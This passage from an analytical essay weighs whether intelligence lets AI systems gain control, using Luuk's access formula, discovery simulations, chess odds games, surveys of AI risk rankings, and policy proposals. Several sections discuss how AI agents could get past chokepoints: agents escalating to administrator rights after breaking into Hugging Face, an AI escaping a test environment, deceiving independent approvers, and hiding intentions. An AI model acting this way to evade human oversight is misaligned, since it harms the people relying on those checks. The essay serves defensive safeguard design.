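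The essay's better objection is to comparing AI with people who have AI's help. Under that comparison, any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, so by definition AI can never pull ahead. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the human had stopped adding anything to such teams by about 2013.

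Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks reward sheer computation as chess does. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI model beat professional canvassers at raising money for a charity, although giving away a few pence of a bonus is a very mild sacrifice. On forecasting, the LessWrong essay cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. On the Institute's trend, that gap would close by mid-2027.

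The distinction between capability and power would hold even if both predictions failed, because it is about what people let systems do. Evidence that people give systems more permissions as the systems become more capable would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than those failures would. Kapoor debated this in May 2025 with Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor expected people to keep a role in monitoring and checking AI, while Lifland thought that role would last only until AI systems became better at monitoring than people.

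Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But in a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything. An intruder with a capable model can start with systems that anyone can reach over the internet.

### Intelligence, knowledge and access

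Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, has turned a similar distinction into a formula. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, writes an agent's impact on the world as

IKC + KC + C

Each letter is a score between 0 and 1 for a particular field, goal and period. *I* is intelligence, and a score of 1 means more of it would no longer help. *K* is knowledge the agent can use for the task. *C* measures the range of actions the agent can carry out, given its permissions, tools and physical reach. Luuk calls *C* control, but "access" is a better word, because an agent may have many actions open to it without determining what anyone else does.

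The three terms stand for three ways of having an effect:

- **C** is the effect of access alone. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health.
- **KC** is the effect of following a known procedure, as a technician does with a manual and a key to the control room.
- **IKC** is the effect of working out something new and then using it.

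Intelligence becomes power only when multiplied by knowledge and access. Luuk illustrates the need for knowledge with Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and two thousand years of measurements.

Every term contains *C*, so an agent with no access has no impact, however intelligent it is. In practice, no system that people use has a score of exactly zero, because answering a question is an action and somebody may do what the answer suggests.

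Suppose a brilliant adviser scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.9 for knowledge and 0.1 for access. The adviser's impact is 0.081 + 0.09 + 0.1, or about 0.27. A dull minister who scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 has an impact of 0.027 + 0.27 + 0.9, or about 1.2, more than four times the adviser's.

The formula makes this result almost inevitable. It can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + IK), so doubling an agent's access always doubles its impact. Raising its intelligence from 0 to 1 increases its impact by at most half, even with perfect knowledge. Luuk chose to weight the three terms equally, and he describes the sum as an accounting device rather than a measured law. If the term that includes intelligence had a weight of 100, intelligence would matter far more, though an agent without access would still have no impact. The formula is therefore a statement of the view that access matters most, but it doesn't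 provide evidence for that view.

It also describes a single moment, whereas an agent can use its intelligence to gain access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began with little more than a shared package server and ended with administrator rights over another company's machines. Luuk deals with this by listing what would have to happen for an AI to cause a catastrophe *fast*, which he takes to mean within minutes to a couple of weeks:

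1. Someone creates a superintelligent system.
2. The system already has the knowledge it needs, or acquires it fast.
3. It turns that knowledge into access to something catastrophic, also fast.
4. It uses that access to cause the catastrophe, again without delay.

If any step fails or is slow, the fast route won't work, though slower ones might. Luuk thinks the second and third steps are the weak points. If the AI has to invent something physical, such as a new pathogen, he expects it to get stuck on the second step because experiments take time. He accepts that both steps could be fast if the whole route runs through software.

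### How far better choices speed up discovery

To estimate how much intelligence helps with acquiring knowledge, Luuk imagines an agent that has a pool of ideas and must choose which to test next. Some of the ideas are useful and the rest are dead ends. An agent of skill *b* picks the best idea with probability *b*, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas are useful, a random pick succeeds with probability *r*. The chance that the agent's next test is a useful one is therefore

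b + (1 − b)r

With one useful idea in ten, an agent of skill 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. An agent of skill 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The abler agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its lead depends on how rare useful ideas are:

| Share of ideas that are useful | Chance of success, skill 0.9 | Chance of success, skill 0.1 | Abler agent's speed advantage |
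|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 times |

The advantage is small when good ideas are common, because even a poor chooser soon finds one. It grows as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

The time each test takes matters just as much. Suppose a test takes 1 hour in software and 100 hours in a laboratory, and one idea in ten is useful. The abler agent needs 1.1 tests on average to find a useful idea, and the weaker agent needs 5.3. The abler agent therefore takes about 1 hour in software or 110 hours in a laboratory, while the weaker agent takes about 5 hours or 526 hours. The weaker agent working in software finds a useful idea about 20 times as fast as the abler agent working in a laboratory.

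There is good reason to expect intelligence to be useful first in cyberspace, because feedback there is faster. A program can usually detect at once whether an exploit worked. In a laboratory, cells can take days to grow, and a biologist's intelligence doesn't speed up their growth.

Money can partly make up for a lack of skill. If the weaker agent could run 12 laboratory tests at once, choosing each independently, its chance of at least one useful result per round would be about 0.92, slightly better than the stronger agent's 0.91 from a single test. An agent with many laboratories may beat a stronger one with only one, as long as later tests do not depend on the results of earlier ones.

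### The simulations

Luuk then simulated a longer search, in which some discoveries become possible only after others. Each run had 100 possible discoveries. In the harder versions, there were also 900 dead ends, and the agent started with knowledge of a tenth of the discoveries. Luuk tested five levels of skill in six situations, with 100 runs of each. He measured how long the agent took to make every discovery that was still worth making.

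Some situations included chokepoints, which Luuk placed on the ten discoveries that opened the way to the most others. Testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual in software and five times as long in the physical world. The average times, in units of one software test, were:

| Situation | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Perfect chooser | Advantage of skill 0.9 over skill 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
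| Most knowledge available, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Software | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Software with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical world | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical world with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even a perfect chooser took 902 units of time in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in software. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a software test, though he also made the physical discoveries depend more heavily on one another.

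Luuk uses the first two rows to challenge people who expect a sudden takeover. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence adds little, because an ordinary agent solves them almost as quickly. If they are hard, superintelligence gives a large lead, but mainly because the ordinary agent wastes so much time. The more capable agent took about as long in both cases. A large lead over rivals therefore does not imply fast progress, particularly when each test is slow.

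In software, the chokepoints cut the abler agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that they slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. This is true as a ratio, since the abler agent took 4.9 times as long with chokepoints and the weaker one 1.6 times as long. A fixed delay increases a faster agent's time by a larger proportion. But the chokepoints added only 41 units to the abler agent's time, compared with 56 to the weaker agent's, and the abler agent still finished sooner with them than the weaker one did without them. A defender who wants time to react should therefore look at the 41 units rather than the ratio.

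These chokepoints always open if the agent waits, so they resemble a compulsory waiting period more than a colleague who reads a request and refuses it. The simulation may therefore understate what a good chokepoint can do, but it may also overstate it, because no simulated agent can go around one.

### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 is the ratio of two skill scores that Luuk chose. Nobody has measured the skill of a person or a machine on this scale, so the ceiling doesn't establish a limit on what intelligence can do. If ordinary researchers scored 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 100. In one of Luuk's simulations of that case, the more capable agent was about 55 times as fast.

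Luuk also treats skill as a single number, although real intelligence includes applying lessons from one problem to another and planning several steps ahead. He answers that this hardly matters, because even a perfect agent was only 2% to 12% faster than one with skill 0.9. But a "perfect" agent in this model only picks the best next item from a fixed list. It cannot add an idea to the list or notice that ten questions are really the same question.

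He has a partial reply to this as well. In the simulation, some discoveries unlock others, which he regards as a small-scale form of self-improvement, and greater intelligence cannot reduce the number of tests below the minimum that the problem requires. That minimum is fixed in his simulated problems, but a real inventor may find a different route that needs fewer tests.

Much of what people call superintelligence does not count as intelligence in this model. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, points out that predictions of superintelligence mostly describe faster processing, more memory and many copies that share what they learn, which it calls better equipment for the same kind of thinking. Luuk compares agents with the same knowledge and computing budget, so he leaves this equipment out of *I*. Holden Karnofsky's argument about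 300 million copies depends almost entirely on equipment. The copies could test a huge number of ideas at once in software, but in the physical world, as Luuk says, they would need laboratories and permissions, which are forms of access.

Luuk says his strongest assumption is that intelligence cannot shorten a test. An AI system might invent a cheaper experiment, or one that answers several questions at once. Luuk replies that a new method needs testing too, but he concedes that, once tested, it could make later experiments much faster and that his simulation does not allow for this.

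*AI is not normal technology* puts the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, at about 90%, compared with about 40% for earlier methods. Researchers can often use its predictions where they once needed months of laboratory work. But AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that people had worked out experimentally over decades. This supports Luuk's claim that intelligence needs knowledge that somebody first had to collect, and shows that once the knowledge exists, a machine can make the next step much faster.

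The model also does not include discovery by reasoning alone. Luuk argues that an idea about the physical world becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. He accepts that mathematics is an exception but adds that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds a system that uses it.

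The argument that intelligence needs laboratory experiments before it becomes power is weak for cyberthreats, because the target systems already exist. Anyone who finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects them, like those OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026, may gain access without any such experiment.

Finally, nobody in the simulations tries to stop the agent or reach the goal before it does. This leaves out defenses that would help people, such as a security team that notices an intruder and cancels its passwords. It also leaves out competition, the main way a modest lead could become decisive. If two sides are racing for a single prize, the one that is 10% faster may take all of it, so a limit on how much faster an intelligent agent can be doesn't limit how often it wins.

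### Whether a clever enough AI could get past any chokepoint

Luuk also considers the objection that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. He agrees that if this were true, his approach of restricting access would be futile, and the only remaining protection would be an AI that did not want to cause harm. But he does not think the objection follows from superintelligence. The AI would have to locate the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how people have built the particular system.

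The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents soon got past the repairs to its package server, but many of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible for any attacker to exploit, however intelligent. Attackers can still look elsewhere, as many of the agents did, and a company's network offers far more places to look than one program.

Splitting its keys among several parties did not protect Binance from theft, because the hackers used one engineer's computer to reach the system that approves transfers. This suggests that requiring several approvals is a weak chokepoint if one piece of software can supply them all. It is much stronger if each approver has a separate device and checks the request with a person. Luuk makes a similar point about persuasion, arguing that tricking one employee should not be enough if a second has to confirm the request through another channel.

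An AI could try to deceive both employees, and a good deceiver would sometimes succeed, but each additional independent check reduces the odds. Suppose an AI could fool any one approver nine times in ten. It would get past three independent approvers about 73% of the time and ten about 35% of the time. In this invented example, a few checks would not reliably stop a very persuasive AI, but they would still help. The calculation assumes that the approvers do not influence one another, and colleagues usually do.

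Adding approvers takes time and money, which is why companies tend to remove them. Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure favours giving AI systems broad access and dropping approvals. He also accepts that an agent could get past his safeguards and act before anyone can react, for example by transferring money.

### Chess without a queen

Chess, unlike Luuk's model, has opponents, so it can be used to measure roughly how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Computers have been far stronger than the best humans for about two decades, so an even game is no longer interesting. Playing *at odds* means that the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has versions trained for such games.

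For a long time, a grandmaster with an extra knight could beat any computer. In late 2024, a Leela program playing without one of its knights won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side and 10 extra seconds a move (Leela Chess Zero, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, 2024). Against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, it won 6, drew 7 and lost 1 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025).

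Chess programs can now often give up more than a knight at the start of a game and still win. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost a blitz match, with about three minutes a side, to a Leela program that started without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, gives the score as 9.5 to 4.5 in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and writes that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

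In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game series against a program that started without its queen, while the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% against strong players in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave the players an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won, by 20 to 14. Players could often get a draw by repeating moves, but their wins took more than 70 moves on average. The program tended to keep the position blocked, so the human could not use the extra material without giving some of it back.

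More time helps the human a great deal. In November 2025, 17 strong club players and masters in Jerusalem played against programs that started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes a side plus 30 seconds a move, while the programs moved at blitz speed and handled up to a dozen games at once on one computer. The programs won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, where the rook-odds program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

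The program performed at a rating of about 2,909 in the blitz games but only 2,321 in the long games. With a gap of almost 600 points, the stronger player is expected to score about 97%. The Jerusalem field was young and probably better than its ratings, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Kaufman estimates that in long games an international master, the title just below grandmaster, would be an even match for the program without a rook, and a strong grandmaster for the program without a knight. The results so far fit this estimate. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led an eight-game match of long games at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

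Skill can therefore make up for a surprisingly large lack of resources, but the less skilled side can offset much of that advantage by taking longer to think. This is another argument for chokepoints, because they delay an AI system and give the people who oversee it time to find a mistake.

The players in Jerusalem still found it hard to use the extra time well. When the program played without a rook, nobody beat it with a score below 97% on a measure of how closely a player's moves match a strong engine's choices, and some players who scored above 90% lost. According to Kaufman, the program keeps the position so complicated that the human eventually overlooks something. People who control more resources than an AI system may likewise have to make few errors in using them to keep their advantage.

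But chess is close to the best possible case for intelligence. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can try out millions of moves in its memory before it makes one. In Luuk's terms, its tests take almost no resources. The Leela programs had also practised for this kind of game. An AI system trying to take over a country would have no such practice, and it would have to guess at much of the situation.

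The handicap is also milder than it looks, because a program without its queen still has most of its pieces and moves as often as its opponent. A program with only a king cannot win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. An AI system with very little access may be nearer to that position than to Leela's. Unlike chess players, its human opponents could also bring in more resources, call in allies, or switch off the computer.

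Chess also leaves out some advantages a machine could have. A chess player knows when a game has begun, but a real AI system could hide its intentions. It could also act many times before people had met to decide on a response.

The human in the odds matches also isn't allowed to use a chess engine. With a free engine and an extra knight, even a beginner would beat Leela in nearly every game. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that much, even if the beginner would only be copying the engine's moves. Outside chess, people are free to use AI to defend themselves, but they would need a system they could trust that was about as capable as the one they faced.

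## How these arguments set priorities among AI risks

If enough intelligence will eventually get past any safeguard, the safest course is to stop AI systems from becoming that intelligent. If power depends mainly on access, people can let the systems improve and concentrate on controlling what the systems can access. The dispute over whether intelligence enables control therefore affects where governments and companies should direct their money and attention. People also rank AI risks differently because they use different criteria. Some put first the harm that will come soonest, while others choose the likeliest, the deadliest, or the one where extra work would save the most lives.

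### Cyberattacks first

Sella Nevo directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at the think tank RAND. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interviewer asks what concerns him most over the next year, and he names cyberattacks, calling them "the most imminent risk, even if it's not the worst-case scenario". He thinks that within that year criminals could have AI models that break into an entire business network, even if the person directing them has no skill.

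Nevo also says that AI models can already work with *cloud laboratories*, which run experiments ordered remotely, and that the models are getting closer to synthesising pathogens by themselves. If they succeed, novices' poor laboratory skills, which held people back in the 2025 laboratory trial, will matter much less, and his order of priorities may not last long.

Other statements that seem to rank cyberattacks first are also about timing, or do not rank risks at all. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk identified cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate risk from advanced AI, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The Centre studies threats to human survival, so its researchers are unlikely to have been dismissing those threats. That month, the five national cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance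 warned company boards that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. The agencies were comparing cyber risk with its past level, not with the risk of pandemics or war.

The open letter of 27 August 2026 doesn't compare risks either. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed it, according to CBS News. They predict in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months".

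The Ukrainian news site Internetua summarises an Axios story of 17 September in which security specialists said that a wave of AI cyberattacks directed by people was a more realistic and urgent threat than human extinction. Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, said he was worried about a system with too much access doing exactly what someone had told it to do, not about a machine waking up and deciding to destroy humanity.

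Gerry is partly arguing against the idea that a dangerous machine must become conscious or turn evil, which few serious people believe. The Future of Life Institute also rejects it, and its example of a missile that pursues its target is close to what he fears. They disagree mainly about whether limiting access would be enough.

Axios interviewed more than 50 people in technology, business and government, who broadly expected cyberattacks to become more frequent and destructive during 2027, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. The investment firm Bridgewater put the chance of a cyberattack with serious economic consequences in the next year at about 33%. If that rate held for three years, the chance of at least one would be about 70%, a little below the estimate based on past multi-billion-dollar attacks.

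There is good reason to expect cyberattacks before most other AI harms, because attackers can tolerate failure. In *Do humans know when to stop?*, Nageswaran (2026) relays an argument by the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch that an AI that succeeds at hacking tasks half the time is already dangerous, whereas one that replaces a worker must be right nearly all the time, at many kinds of task. An attacker loses a few minutes when an exploit fails, but can lose weeks when an attempt to grow a virus fails.

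People disagree more about how bad the attacks could become. In 2025 John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the damage from past cyberattacks was relatively small. He said that NotPetya was probably the worst, at $10 billion, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. He was speaking before Mythos Preview existed. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main thing that has kept cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage.

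Halstead's figures cover a period when attackers were short of experts, so they are a weak guide to the next few years. But even if attackers had enough experts, offline controls and staff who can run the pumps by hand would still limit the damage. Halstead is probably right that the worst cyberattack would be much less severe than the worst pandemic.

### Loss of control, pathogens and armies first

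In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He considered the risk from existing models low, but Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026) quotes him as worrying about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026).

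He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon had written that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which ranks AI first by severity and likelihood combined.

MyJoyOnline points out that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. This makes his percentage figure hard to assess, because the strongest objections to extinction scenarios concern how an AI would get past chokepoints and then manage without human labour.

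Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the warnings were marketing by companies about to sell shares. But Hubinger also wrote that his employer was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which a company would be unlikely to say in its marketing.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects other estimates of *p(doom)*, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses. The estimates also refer to different events, since "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control to others.

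Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks AI risks in several ways, including by timing. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cyber risks have arrived, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting by itself may not be far behind.

He orders them differently by severity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, biology is "by far" his greatest worry about what individuals and small groups might do with AI. He ranks it above cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

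Amodei argues that anyone now able to release a plague is probably a highly trained specialist with a career to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the skill. An AI that walks people through each step would give the loner the specialist's ability. He concedes that most such people may lack the patience for months of work, or may dislike a weapon that could infect them too. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

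Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial from about the same time are compatible with a doubling but not a tripling.

Amodei worries "likely substantially more" about governments or other large organisations using AI to seize or keep power. Dictators depend on soldiers and police, who refuse some orders that are too cruel. A very large force of autonomous drones would carry out even those orders, and software could search everybody's messages for dissent. Both are forms of misuse, and neither requires an AI cleverer than everyone else, since many obedient AIs would be enough.

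An AI takeover of the internet would be both a cyberthreat and a loss of control. Also in September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and he urged the industry to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), he thought such a swarm could cause billions of dollars of damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. NotPetya has already caused damage in the billions. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blames extremely lax security for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face and thinks the remedy is a better sandbox.

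### What forecasters expect

The most useful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by that date.

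Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The result supports those who put cyberattacks first, but accidental errors share the top place and attract far less public argument. Respondents were also expecting something worse than anything so far, as the NotPetya cyberattack cost a tenth of the survey's threshold.

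The Institute also asked about a catastrophe involving AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These percentages are tiny beside 62%, but a tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so even a 0.08% chance of losing that many means some 660,000 expected deaths. An 18% chance of an event that kills just 50 people means nine. This comparison understates the expected deaths from the smaller event, which could kill far more than 50, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.08% chance from a 0.008% chance. But even if the experts' figure were a hundred times too high, the larger event would still account for about 6,600 expected deaths.

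Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies within ten years is higher than the median expert's estimate, even assuming rapid progress, of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. Some respondents thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything so large could happen. In that case, a bad cyberattack would be a useful warning, but only if the next danger came with the same sort of warning, which a pathogen might not.

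### Why the rankings differ

People can agree on every number and still disagree about which hazard should come first. In an invented example, hazard A is frequent and fairly small, while hazard B is very rare and enormous.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in a year | 20% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 1,000 |
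| Cut in risk from the same effort | 50% | 5% |
| Deaths averted a year | 100 | 50 |

A is far more likely, B has five times the expected deaths, and work on A saves twice as many lives as work on B. Nevo mainly ranks risks by timing and likelihood, while Coxon's claim is closer to one about expected deaths. Someone allocating a budget should care most about the lives that work on each risk would save (the bottom row), which few of the public statements address.

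The bottom row is also the hardest to fill in. If the same effort cut B by more than 10%, B would come first again. Work on A has diminishing returns, since halving A a second time averts only 50 deaths, the same as the first piece of work on B. So even someone who puts A first has a reason to start on B fairly soon.

Uncertainty about B can change the order by itself. Suppose someone thinks B's yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. The average is about 0.05%, five times the original figure, because almost all of it comes from the high guess. Expected deaths rise to about 5,000 a year, and a 5% cut averts about 250. Someone who is very unsure can therefore reasonably put a remote catastrophe first. But a poorly supported number can outweigh a well-measured one in the same way, so the high guess needs some evidence of its own.

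The table counts only people who die in the event, so a loss of control that left everyone alive would not register in it. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will rank extinction far above everything else, even if it is very unlikely. Many people reject counting those generations.

One reason Amodei puts biology above cyberattacks is that biological attacks are harder to defend against. He means that defence is hard once a pathogen is spreading, so the effort has to come earlier, in safeguards on AI models and the sale of DNA. His reasoning fits this scheme awkwardly, because difficulty of defence seems like a reason to spend the next dollar on something else. But the early safeguards could be cheap relative to the harm. Anthropic runs a filter that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says it adds close to 5% to the cost of running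 some models.

### What companies and legislators guard against

The leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to test for particular dangers and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. In their 2025 versions, these overlapped a good deal:

- **OpenAI** tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
- **Google DeepMind** tracked these and also nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, and had begun to address models that might undermine human control.
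- **Anthropic** set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research. It monitored hacking ability without a formal threshold.

None of these frameworks sets a threshold for autonomous weapons or for governments using AI to hold on to power, which Amodei thinks is the greater worry. They measure what a model can do, but the second danger depends more on who is using it. The frameworks also don't cover the ordinary errors in infrastructure that forecasters rank near the top of AI risks.

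The safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public model follow the same pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This arrangement protects against misuse by customers, but it would do little about a model that pursued its own aims inside the company that built it, where staff may test it with the filters off.

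Legislators have cited both cyberattacks and loss of control as reasons to regulate AI. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LawAI reports that Trahan had written that Mythos's hacking ability moved her to support an earlier draft. In a release from Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, another supporter, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment.

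Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

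Amodei's proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the use of AI to do AI research, which could speed up the other three. An outside tester would check the most powerful models for all four, and the government could block a release. Like the frameworks, this arrangement makes it unnecessary to rank the dangers. The proposal leaves out autonomous weapons, but he asks for separate rules to put them under the oversight of courts and legislatures.

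### Limiting AI, restricting access and building resilience

Views about intelligence and control have more influence on which remedy people choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* separates people who think AI is largely a mirage, people who treat it as a normal technology, and people who expect it to become an autonomous power. The first group worries about fraud and wasted money, and the second about brittle systems and more people gaining dangerous abilities. Loss of control is mainly a worry for those who expect an autonomous power.

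#### Limiting how capable AI becomes

People who believe that greater intelligence brings control have the strongest reason to limit how intelligent AI becomes, because they expect every other barrier to fail eventually. Anthropic has said that if there were an effective way to slow AI development, using it "would likely be a good thing", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that AI systems able to build their own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

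The case for a limit doesn't depend on the tiger argument. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give power to whoever uses it and make dangerous technologies easier to develop, whether or not it goes rogue. Nielsen adds that much work on alignment speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026) starts from present harm, such as amateurs who used AI to hack more than 100 companies for as little as $50 each, and calls for a freeze on developing more advanced models.

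A limit on new models is the only remedy that would work against an AI too clever for any safeguard. It is also the hardest to bring about, since companies and countries would each have to trust that their rivals were obeying it. Even a freeze on new models would not prevent harm that existing ones can do. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to hacking tools, according to the Greek site Enikos, which cites a Washington Post article. The user names a target and the software works out how to break in. Hackers used it to steal personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Its developer had taken it down in October, but other people already had copies.

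#### Restricting access

Restricting access suits people who agree with Luuk that intelligence becomes power only where it has something to act on. It can mean two policies, which need different enforcers. One limits what an AI system may access, for instance by giving it few permissions and requiring a second person's approval, and is up to each organisation that uses AI. The other limits who may use the strongest models, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, and works only until somebody publishes a similar model for anyone to download.

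Governments can restrict physical supplies too. An MIT study found that 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei, who cites the study, supports a law requiring companies to screen orders, which the United States does not have. Mandatory screening seems like one of the better options available, because it interrupts a step that even a brilliant attacker has to take and would remain useful even if every worry about AI proved mistaken. It will become less effective as benchtop machines let more people make DNA themselves.

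#### Making society more resilient

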